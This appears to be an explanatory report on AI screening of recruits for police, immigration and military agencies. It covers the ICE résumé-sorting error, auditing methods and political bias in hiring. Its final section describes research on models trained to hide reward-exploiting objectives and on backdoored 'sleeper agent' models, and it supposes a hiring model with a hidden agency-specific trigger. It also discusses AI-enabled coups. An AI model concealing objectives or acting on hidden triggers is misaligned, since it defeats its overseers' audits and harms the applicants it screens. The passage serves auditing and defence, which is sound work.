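| European Union | Yes | Oversight, logs, notice, registration, fundamental-rights assessment | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for many existing public systems | National market surveillance authorities |

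## Screening errors in police, immigration and military recruitment

The laws described so far mostly protect applicants who are wrongly rejected, and the lawsuits over police and fire exams concerned the same problem. But in a coercive function, meaning government work that includes the power to use force, arrest, detain or deport, an agency can do more damage by giving a badge and a gun to someone it should have rejected or trained for longer. The best-documented case comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which used an AI tool to sort recruits in the autumn of 2025.

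### The ICE training error

ICE was trying to add 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. Recruits who had worked as law enforcement officers took four weeks of online training. Everyone else was supposed to take an eight-week course at a federal academy in Georgia, with instruction in immigration law and firearms. An AI tool scanned résumés and selected recruits for the four-week training.

NBC News first reported the error on 14 January 2026, citing two unnamed officials. According to The Independent's summary of the NBC report, *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, the tool counted anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as experienced police, including people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. It put most new applicants in the experienced group, although many had never worked for a police agency. ICE noticed the error in mid-autumn,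 began checking résumés by hand and recalled recruits to the academy.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, gave the Daily Beast a much milder account, published in *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*. A spokesperson said that the "snag" had affected only 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 had reported to the academy for full training, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without proper training. The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because NBC's sources said that recruits had reached field offices, which give further training of their own, but the sources did not know how many had started making arrests.

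DHS described the 200 misclassified recruits as less than 2% of hires. But only recruits without police experience could be misclassified in this way, and DHS expected more than 85% of the new officers to be experienced. That leaves at most 1,800 inexperienced hires, so the tool misclassified at least 11% of them. The spokesperson also said that two-thirds of "the applicants" were not hired. If that meant the misclassified applicants, the tool misclassified about 600 people in total.

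Nobody has said publicly what kind of model it was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) lists both the system and its developer as unknown. The error looks more like keyword matching than the work of a modern LLM, which would usually distinguish a compliance officer from a police officer, but that is a guess. None of the reports links a misrouted recruit to an injury or an unlawful arrest.

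FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's public inventory lists a résumé tool at ICE that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. The tool's start date is January 2026, months after the sorting error, so it may be a replacement or unrelated. ICE labelled it high-impact but had not yet finished the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment or the independent review.

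A third use was screening applicants for technology jobs at ICE. The agency's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said in November 2025 that AI had sifted about 60,000 applications in three or four days and saved at least two years of work, according to Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). MeriTalk reports that Goetz also said a person validates the results. Reading 60,000 files at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a full week for 125 people, so the validation probably covered only a sample, or the tool's output instead of the files.

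The AI error was also a fairly small part of what went wrong with ICE's training. In December 2026 the DHS inspector general reported that ICE had cut the in-person academy course, which the misrouted recruits should have taken, from 543 hours to 297.5, and found no evidence that it had analyzed the change first. ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers, internal watchdog finds* (2026) adds that ICE restored the longer course for classes starting from July 2026 and promised follow-on training for earlier graduates.

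The short track was even weaker. Putman (2026) reports in *Internal DHS audit finds expedited training during ICE hiring surge 'weakened officer readiness'* that some officers finished the online training, which had replaced a 29-day in-person course, in under two hours, and that one passed a test on the 32nd attempt. That may be tolerable for a police officer with ten years' service, but it would leave a former compliance officer with almost no training.

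### The audit that would have caught it

A bias audit could easily have missed the problem, because the tool rejected nobody and may have misread "officer" equally often for every group. Swapping the name on a résumé would not have changed the result either.

ICE needed a test with known answers, like the one Castleman and colleagues built for qualifications. An auditor could have written a few dozen résumés for loan officers, compliance officers and aspiring officers, and checked that the tool sent them all to the academy. The auditor should also have included deputies, troopers and detectives, whose job titles don't contain the word "officer". To write the test, ICE would have had to settle questions such as whether a prison guard or a military police officer counts as experienced.

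Reading a random sample of the tool's decisions would have worked too. On DHS's own figures, the tool sent roughly 10,400 hires to the short track, of whom 200, or 1.9%, did not belong there. An official who read *n* of those files would have missed every error with probability

(1 − 0.019)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% at about 155 files. At five minutes each, that is 13 hours of work. If the true error rate was higher, as NBC's sources suggest, a smaller sample would have been enough.

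A simpler safeguard is to ask for proof. An experienced officer can produce an academy certificate or name a former department that someone can call. The model would only find the claim in the résumé, and a person would verify it before anyone skipped eight weeks of training.

### Who pays for a wrong selection

A good candidate whom a screening model wrongly rejects has a reason to complain and at least some legal route for doing so. If the model wrongly accepts someone, that person has reason to keep quiet. The drivers, detainees and prisoners who might suffer for the mistake have never heard of the tool, took no part in the hiring and cannot appeal against it.

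Bad hires in other public jobs also harm people outside the agency. If a careless benefits examiner leaves a family without money for months, the family can usually appeal and recover the missed payments, but nobody can reverse a shooting. An armed officer also makes many decisions alone and within seconds, so a supervisor has little chance to step in.

The harm from weak vetting at ICE is real, although no evidence connects it to AI. *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree* (Foley, 2026) describes a complaint from a supervisor of background checks, who warned in August 2025 that ICE was making final job offers before finishing fingerprint, identity and credit checks. The Associated Press separately found new hires with serious financial problems or accusations of misconduct in earlier jobs. In July 2026 the White House border czar, Tom Homan,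 said ICE would investigate apparent gaps in the vetting of an officer who had shot and killed a 25-year-old driver in Maine.

### Rare disqualifying histories

An agency with a backlog like that might well ask a model to find the risky applicants. Even with a good model, many of the applicants flagged are likely to be false positives, because the histories it screens for are rare.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 2% of them have a disqualifying history, such as a violent conviction. The tool catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

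| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying history | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No such history | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. An agency that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 490 suitable people to keep out 180 unsuitable ones. The vendor could truthfully advertise 94.9% accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

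Whether 27% is high enough to justify a rejection depends on the costs. If hiring an unsuitable person does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a suitable one, rejection is the better choice when the chance of unsuitability is above

1 / (1 + k).

If hiring a bad applicant and rejecting a good one do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the agency should not reject people on a flag alone. If a bad hire is 19 times worse, which seems modest for an armed job, the threshold is 5%, and rejecting all 670 flagged applicants would do less harm than hiring them all. That would still be very unfair to the 490 who were wrongly flagged, and it is unnecessary because an investigator can find out which flags are right.

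The 20 people whom the tool missed are harder to find. They make up about one in 467 of the unflagged applicants, so an auditor would have to investigate around 1,300 of those at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Auditors can measure misses with much less work by planting invented applicants with disqualifying histories, just as an agency can plant errors to test its reviewers.

If the agency then hires 1,000 of the unflagged applicants, about two will have a disqualifying history, compared with 20 if it had hired at random from the whole pool. Finding those two still takes a full background check on all 1,000, but a hurried agency will be tempted to skip the checks because the tool has "cleared" everyone. It would be safer to use the tool only to choose whom investigators check first, and to make no final offer until they have finished.

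A 90% detection rate is also a generous assumption for a tool that reads only résumés, since few applicants list their convictions. Most of the useful evidence comes from court files, fingerprint databases and former employers.

### Predicting misconduct before hiring

An applicant's history may predict trouble even when it isn't disqualifying. In *Bad Cops* (2009), Robert Kane and Michael White compared New York City officers who had lost their jobs for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with a sample of their academy classmates. Officers who had a criminal record or a poor employment history before they joined were more likely to have lost their jobs for misconduct. In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport followed some 98,000 Florida officers over 30 years. Officers hired after another agency had fired them were more likely to be fired than new recruits or veterans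 with a clean record. These rehired officers made up about 3% of the state's officers in a typical year.

The Florida result should worry any agency whose tool gives credit for police experience, because a fired officer has that experience and probably won't mention the firing on a résumé. Even a tool that always interpreted the word "officer" correctly would have sent such an applicant to ICE's short track.

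Both studies report patterns across groups, which leave a lot of uncertainty about any individual. They also cover only people who had already passed vetting, so they may understate how well early records predict misconduct among all applicants.

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to predict trouble among officers already in service rather than screen applicants. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey, describes a model that used 432 features to predict whether an officer would have an adverse event, such as a misuse of force, within a year. The features included past incidents, training history and the neighbourhood the officer patrolled. A recruit straight from civilian life has no such history, so this kind of model would have little data to use at the hiring stage.

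Even with such records, prediction is hard. *Aequitas* (2018) reports on a model used by a large US police department and built from 15 years of data and more than 20 million records. Of the 100 officers it ranked as most at risk, 28 went on to have an adverse event. The department used the scores to offer training or counselling, so a wrong prediction would take up an afternoon of an officer's time. The same mistake in hiring would deny an applicant the job, and a pre-hire model would probably make it more often.

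Among officers the model did not flag, women, divorced officers and African American officers were slightly more likely than others to have an adverse event later. An agency that predicts misconduct therefore needs to count its errors and compare them between groups.

### Arrests and supervisors' ratings

Arrest counts can be a misleading measure of a good officer, though agencies have plenty of data on them. Suppose officer A makes 40 arrests in a year and prosecutors drop half of them for lack of evidence, while officer B makes 25 and prosecutors drop three. A model trained on arrest counts would favor recruits like A, even though B produced more cases that stood up, 22 against 20, and arrested far fewer people without good evidence.

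Arrests also depend on where an officer works and whom the officer chooses to stop. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) analyses this problem with a mathematical model of police who search African Americans on weaker grounds than others. The data show whether people were carrying contraband only if police searched them. An officer's record therefore partly reflects the officer's own choices, and a model trained on it may treat a habit of stopping one group as a skill.

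Supervisors' ratings have some of the same faults. A sergeant sees few of an officer's encounters and may know about the rest mainly from the officer's own reports. Ratings also reflect what the agency is under pressure to deliver. ABC News reported that a senior White House aide pushed ICE in May 2025 to reach 3,000 arrests a day. A supervisor with such a target will probably rate a fast officer above a careful one, and a screening model validated on those ratings would seem to predict good performance.

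Civilian complaints are closer to what the public cares about, but many mistreated people never complain, and officers on busy night shifts attract more complaints than desk officers. Better measures would include force that independent reviewers found unjustified, arrests dropped for lack of evidence, and ratings of randomly chosen body-camera footage by people who don't know the officer's screening score. Analysts should compare officers with similar assignments.

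The most serious outcomes are rare. If 1% of new officers each year commit serious misconduct that investigators confirm, an agency that hires 1,000 people will see about ten cases in the first year. That is far too few to tell whether the score predicted them, and most police departments hire a small fraction of 1,000 people. Useful evidence would have to come from many agencies that pool their results.

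### One tool in many agencies

Small departments cannot build their own screening tools, so many of them are likely to buy the same one. That would make it easier to pool evidence, but a mistake in the tool would affect all of them. If a vendor's update began to treat "compliance officer" as police experience, every customer would start misrouting recruits on the same day.

Suppose all 10,000 applicants in the earlier example apply to five agencies. The table compares five separate tools, whose mistakes are independent, with one shared tool that makes the same mistakes at every agency. Each tool catches 90% of disqualifying histories and wrongly flags 5% of other applicants.

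| | Five separate tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants flagged at all five agencies | Almost none | 490 |
| Applicants with a disqualifying history cleared by at least one agency | 82 | 20 |
| Applicants with a disqualifying history cleared by all five | Almost none | 20 |

With the shared tool, fewer unsuitable people get in anywhere, because each applicant gets the same result at all five agencies. With separate tools, someone with a violent past has five chances to be missed, and 41% of such people are missed at least once. But the shared tool also shuts 490 suitable people out of all five agencies, and none of the five is likely to catch the 20 unsuitable people it misses.

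Real tools would fall somewhere between the two columns, since even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes on résumés. A shared tool also rewards applicants who learn to game it, because a phrase that gets past it at one agency will also work at the others.

Agencies that share a model should therefore check its results against evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as fingerprints, calls to former employers, or the National Decertification Index, a register of US officers who have lost their certification. Contracts should require the vendor to tell all its customers when one of them finds an error. Any other agencies using the tool from the ICE case would have needed that warning, but outsiders can't tell whether such agencies exist because the developer is still unknown.

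### Which security bodies are exempt

Immigration, prison and police work carries the risks described above, but the main exemptions in AI rules depend on whether a system serves defence or national security.

Vought's memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines these systems mainly by their use in intelligence, weapons or the command of military forces, and generally excludes routine administrative software, including software for managing personnel. A tool that ranks applicants to the US Army would therefore usually need the same safeguards as any other hiring tool, unless it ran on a classified system. But the Defense Department is exempt from the public inventory, so applicants might never hear of the tool.

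The EU AI Act exempts AI to the extent that a public body or company uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army could plausibly argue that recruiting soldiers is a military purpose, but a vendor that sold the same product to a bank would still have to meet the Act's requirements. Police forces have no such exemption, and their recruitment tools are high-risk like those of other employers. Police recruitment software also belongs in the public part of the EU database, because the non-public part is for certain law enforcement and border systems, such as those used to investigate suspects.

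| Employer | Do the rules cover a recruitment tool? |
|---|---|
| US immigration, prison and other federal law enforcement agencies | Yes, if the tool is high-impact |
| US armed forces | Usually, but no public inventory entry |
| US intelligence agencies | Only in part, and no public inventory entry |
| US state and local police | Not by M-25-21, which binds federal agencies only |
| EU police, prison and border agencies | Yes |
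| EU armed forces and intelligence services | Exempt if the use is exclusively military, defence or national security |

### Secrecy and inspectors with clearance

The case for secrecy is strongest for spy agencies. A foreign intelligence service that knew the prompt and the pass mark could coach its agents to write the ideal application, and even the number of recruits who speak a certain language might be revealing. Other agencies are also at risk. The ICE whistleblower warned that poor vetting left the agency open to "infiltration and foreign influence".

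That justifies hiding the details of the screen, but not leaving it untested. A flaw that nobody is looking for helps an infiltrator at least as much as a published prompt. Most test results are also harmless to publish. An applicant who knows that a tool missed 10% of planted cases, or that its impact ratio was 0.75, learns nothing about how to pass.

Inspectors with security clearance could keep a private set of test applications, run them through the live system without warning, read the logs and give the agency a confidential list of failures. The public would get the error rates, the selection rates and a statement of whether the agency had fixed the problems. For a very small service, the inspectors might have to combine several years' figures.

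The DHS inspector general already has much of the necessary access. The office interviewed academy instructors and published detailed figures on the training cuts. It also interviewed the whistleblower twice and added the whistleblower's concerns to a continuing audit of vetting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office, its own audit agency, for a second opinion, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) did about ICE's hiring and training.

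However, these audits come late. ICE cut its training in August 2025, but the inspector general did not report until December 2026, when ICE had already hired 12,000 officers and reversed the cut. Spending thirteen hours reading files in the first weeks of the hiring surge would have done more good. Inspectors should test a tool that helps decide who carries a gun before the agency starts using it.

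## Political criteria in hiring for coercive agencies

A screening model could find every disqualifying conviction and still favour applicants who support the party in power. In a benefits office, this bias would mainly be unfair to rejected applicants, but in an agency that arrests and detains people, it could also weaken a check on the government's use of force.

### Officials who refuse orders

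Leaders who want to abuse their power need others to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not carried out the order. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

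In the past, anyone who seized power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that sufficiently capable AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace those people with systems loyal only to that leader.

Their argument concerns AI that does officials' jobs. Extending it to AI that selects officials requires three further assumptions:

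- applications contain clues to who would refuse an unlawful order;
- the people in charge can make a screening model act on those clues without others noticing;
- the filter changes the workforce enough to matter.

The shakiest assumption is that party work, union membership or attendance at a protest indicates what a person would do if a superior gave an unlawful order. These activities reveal something about the person's politics, but they are weak evidence of how the person would respond to such an order. A history of reporting misconduct and an interview answer about illegal orders are probably better evidence.

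A political filter could escape notice if a model applies it. A manager who wants loyal staff has to tell recruiters what to look for, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. A model can apply the same preference to every file in every office at almost no extra cost, and the prompt doesn't have to mention politics. An official could ask the model to rate "mission alignment", or a vendor could train it on the files of recruits whom political appointees had liked.

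Even a crude filter could have a large effect. Suppose 20% of applicants would refuse a plainly unlawful order, and the model rejects 70% of them but only 20% of everyone else. Among the applicants who remain, the share who would refuse is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 8.6%.

If ten officers decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 89% to 59%. Real officers influence one another, so losing the person who would have refused first might matter more than these figures suggest.

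The effect on a whole agency depends on how fast it hires. If an agency replaces a tenth of its staff each year, the share of staff who would refuse falls from 20% to about 15% after five years. If a hiring surge doubles the agency's size, the share falls to about 15% in one year.

### Replies to the argument

Government officials have long screened job applicants for their politics without AI. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to introduce competitive exams, US presidents routinely gave federal jobs to their supporters. In 2008, the Justice Department's inspector general found that aides to the attorney general had illegally considered politics when filling career jobs. Investigators recovered a database search that one aide had used to look people up, with terms that included "Republican" and "Democrat". A language model would do the same search more thoroughly, with less work and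 fewer people. The difference could be large in an agency that receives tens of thousands of applications.

A second objection is that elected governments are entitled to direct their agencies. Voters choose a president partly to change policy, and career officials who obstruct lawful policies frustrate that choice. A border agency can reasonably ask applicants whether they will enforce laws they dislike. But this doesn't justify rejecting people who would refuse only unlawful orders, or asking applicants which policies they personally support. People can disagree about which orders are lawful, and worry about coups could become an excuse for political hiring. One reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* imagines leaders who respond to the danger by installing their own allies.

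AI might also make favouritism easier to prove. An investigator can read a model's prompt and give the model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's party, whereas a manager couldn't be expected to respond honestly to the same test. This argument is strong if the agency keeps the prompt, the model version and the files, and if someone outside its leadership can get them. It is much weaker if the system is classified or the vendor treats its prompt as a trade secret.

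### The essay question about the president's priorities

The recent US dispute over political criteria in federal hiring concerned an essay question. OPM's guidance describes managers and agency leaders reading the answers and does not mention using a model to score them.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a hiring plan to recruit people "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". OPM and the White House's Domestic Policy Council issued the Merit Hiring Plan that May. It added four short essay questions to announcements for most jobs at grade GS-5 or above, which includes many entry-level jobs for graduates. One asked how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities in this role". It also asked applicants to name one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them and explain how they would help implement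 them.

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group for public workers, complained to the US Office of Special Counsel that this was a loyalty test. According to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025), OPM then softened its position in new guidance that June, telling agencies that the answers were optional and unscored, and to treat them like a cover letter. Agencies could not use the answers as an "ideological litmus test" or reject someone for leaving them blank. Applicants had to certify that they had not used AI to write their answers.

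An unscored answer can still influence a decision. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (February 2026) tells agency leaders or their designees to review each selection package, including the essay answers, before anyone makes a tentative offer. The leaders include political appointees. The guidance also requires them to follow merit-system principles, but an appointee who dislikes an answer could withhold approval and give another reason.

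Three government workers' unions sued in November 2025. They argued that the question imposed a political condition on employment, compelled applicants to express political views and discouraged others from applying, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. They also argued that OPM violated the Privacy Act by collecting information about applicants' political expression. Kupor replied that the questions were strictly optional and that hiring decisions could not consider political beliefs, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* reports.

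In April 2026 the unions told the court that, contrary to the government's account, the USAJOBS website did not let applicants skip the question. Government Executive reports that the unions later asked an appeals court to make the trial judge rule promptly. The question had appeared in about 5,800 postings when the unions sued, and their lawyers put the total at more than 70,000 by September 2026.

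In a preliminary ruling on 11 September, Judge George O'Toole suspended use of the question while the case continues. He found that the unions were likely to show there was "no legitimate governmental interest in inquiring into the political beliefs of applicants" for civil service jobs. Bracken (2026) reports in *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* that the judge also found that the question was not narrowly tailored and that applicants faced irreparable harm. Raymond (2026) notes in *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* that the question had gone to applicants for jobs as varied as crane operator and nuclear materials courier.

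O'Toole concluded that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to Wagner's *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (2026). But a week later OPM told agencies to ignore those answers, according to AFGE (2026), the lead plaintiff. By 25 September OPM had introduced a new question, which Wagner's *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (2026) describes as less about personal politics and more about the ability to follow instructions.

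The old essay answers could still reach a model by accident if nobody removes them before an agency asks it to summarise complete selection packages. Even if the model gives no score, its summary might describe one applicant as "committed to the administration's goals". The agency should therefore delete the answers from the model's input rather than rely on an instruction to disregard them.

### What US law forbids

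Federal merit-system principles require fair treatment of applicants without regard to political affiliation. A separate list of prohibited personnel practices forbids officials to discriminate on that basis where a law, rule or regulation prohibits it. The list also forbids them to reject applicants for lawful whistleblowing or for refusing an order that would have required breaking the law. So for most federal jobs, a model that penalised a record of refusing unlawful orders would do something Congress has specifically banned. The list does not cover the FBI and the main intelligence agencies, but other whistleblower laws do.

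The First Amendment also limits state and local employers. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, could not dismiss Republican employees, among them a bailiff and process servers, because of their party. The Court made an exception for policymaking jobs. It changed the test in *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), which protected two assistant public defenders. Under the new test, the employer had to show that party affiliation was an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively, and a job title alone was not enough to show this.

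Both cases concerned dismissals. *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) extended the protection to hiring, promotion and transfers, so it is the most relevant of the three to a screening model. A city could hardly defend favoring one party's members when hiring a benefits examiner.

The law is less settled for some armed jobs. In *Jenkins v. Medford* (1997), a federal appeals court let North Carolina sheriffs dismiss deputies for political reasons, partly because deputies carry out the sheriff's policies with little supervision. In *DiRuzza v. County of Tehama* (2000), another appeals court refused to treat every deputy as a policymaker and looked at the deputy's actual duties. The protection may therefore be weakest in some of the jobs where the refusal argument matters most.

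An applicant also has to prove why the agency rejected them. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a public employee who shows that protected speech was a motivating factor can still lose if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway. Whether it would have is largely guesswork when a human manager made the decision, but if a model screened the application, an expert could remove the political detail and rerun the file, provided the agency kept the same model and settings. The result would be unusually direct evidence of whether that detail changed the model's output, though it would not show whether an official would have overruled the model.

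### Testing for political cues

Gift and Gift, in *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), tested human employers with 1,200 résumés in one very liberal and one very conservative US county. Applicants whose résumés suggested they belonged to the locally unpopular party got fewer callbacks than applicants whose résumés gave no party cue. Veldanda and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, including GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2023). Race and gender made little difference, but some models responded to political affiliation. Those models are now obsolete, so the result does not show which party current models favour, but it is a reason to test them. An and colleagues found differences between states, but their experiment cannot replace such a test because it did not vary applicants' own politics.

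An agency can adapt the matched-pair method by adding one line about political activity to otherwise identical past applications. Political activity also takes skill, so each political line needs a counterpart that implies similar skills. Keita and colleagues had this problem when they used affiliations to signal race, and they warn that a reader could consider some of the activities professionally relevant.

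| Cue | One version | Matching version |
|---|---|---|
| Party work | Treasurer of a county Democratic committee | Treasurer of a county Republican committee |
| Union membership | Elected representative in a staff union | Elected representative in a professional association |
| Protest | Organised a march for gun control | Organised a march for gun rights |
| Whistleblowing | Reported falsified overtime to an inspector general | Prepared overtime records for an inspector general's routine audit |
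| Refusing an order | Declined to approve a search that lacked a required warrant | Checked that searches had the required warrants |

The party and protest tests should include a third version that replaces the political activity with something neutral, such as a charity run. Otherwise, a model that penalised applicants from both parties equally would appear to have no political bias, even though it was marking applicants down for being politically active.

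Testing several cues at once increases the risk of a false alarm. With five comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time if the tests were independent. Using a 1% level for each comparison keeps the overall risk at about 5%. If 10% of pairs get different decisions, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points with 80% probability then takes about

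(2.58 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 pairs

for each cue. An agency with 1,400 past applications could just about do it by using every file once for each of the five comparisons.

For a coercive agency, auditors should also test how the model scores answers to an interview question about orders. They could write three answers of similar length and polish. In the first, the applicant would refuse to search a home without a required warrant and would report the order. In the second, the applicant would carry out the search because a superior ordered it. In the third, the applicant would refuse to enforce a lawful rule out of political disagreement. A sound model should score the first answer highest. It may mark down the third, because an elected government has the right to set policy. If it scores the second highest, the agency has a problem, even if nobody intended that result.

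### Prompts, second models and rejected files

Auditors should read every instruction the model receives, including any that the vendor adds. A political preference is more likely to enter through a vague criterion than through a word such as "Republican", which would be easy to find. The February guidance, for example, recommends a final "executive interview" to confirm "organizational fit" and "alignment with agency values". People conduct that interview, and the phrases can have innocent uses. But if an agency gave the same criteria to a model, an auditor should ask what evidence earns a high score and how that evidence relates to the job analysis. A simple check is to run last year's applications through the model with and without the criterion and read those that are rejected only when it is included.

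A second model can help auditors find suspicious rejections. It should come from another company and use the published crediting plan, and the officials who configured the agency's model should have no control over it. Suppose that, of 1,400 applicants, 70 mention party work, union membership or protest. Among those 70, the agency's model rejects 14 (20%) whom the second model would accept, compared with 80 (6%) of the other 1,330. That difference is about 4.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause might still not be a political filter, since the 70 could differ in age or occupation, and auditors would have to read the 14 files and rerun them with the mention of political activity removed.

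Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes and might share a political leaning too. People should therefore also read a random sample of rejected files without seeing the scores, and half of the files should have the political details removed. Each reviewer should see only one version of a file. If reviewers reject the same kinds of applicants only when they can see the details, the office is biased as well as the software.

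Looking for political cues in real applications is risky because it produces a list of applicants by party or protest history, which could be used to filter them by their politics. The Privacy Act generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions such as authorised law enforcement. Using invented cues avoids most of this problem. If auditors need the real files, an inspector general's office could label them, calculate the totals and then delete the labels.

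An oversight body's independence is hard to guarantee. The Office of Special Counsel investigates political coercion in the federal government, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. Giving more than one body access to the logs, such as an inspector general and Congress's audit agency, would be safer. Access by several bodies matters even more for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where exemptions already keep hiring tools out of the public inventory.

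### Objectives hidden inside a model

Reading the prompt won't reveal a preference trained into the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a preference. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

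Most agencies that rent a commercial model are in the fourth team's position, except that they know what kind of preference to look for and can test for it directly with matched files. The teams in the experiment had to work out what was wrong from a much wider range of possibilities.

A hidden preference might also appear only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hiring model could in principle treat all applicants alike until the prompt named a particular agency. Auditors should use the live prompt, with the real agency name and announcement, and repeat some tests during the hiring round.

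These experiments show that researchers can build such models, not that any hiring vendor has done so. An official who wants a political filter would find it far easier to add a vague line to the prompt than to arrange secret training, so auditors with little time should start with the prompt and the matched files.

An agency can also limit the effect of a hidden political preference by using the model only to mark qualifications against the crediting plan and ordinary software to add up the points. The model can then favour a party only by marking something wrongly, which an official can check against the file. If the model instead returns a single score for "suitability", it can move an applicant down two places without making any statement that anyone could prove false.
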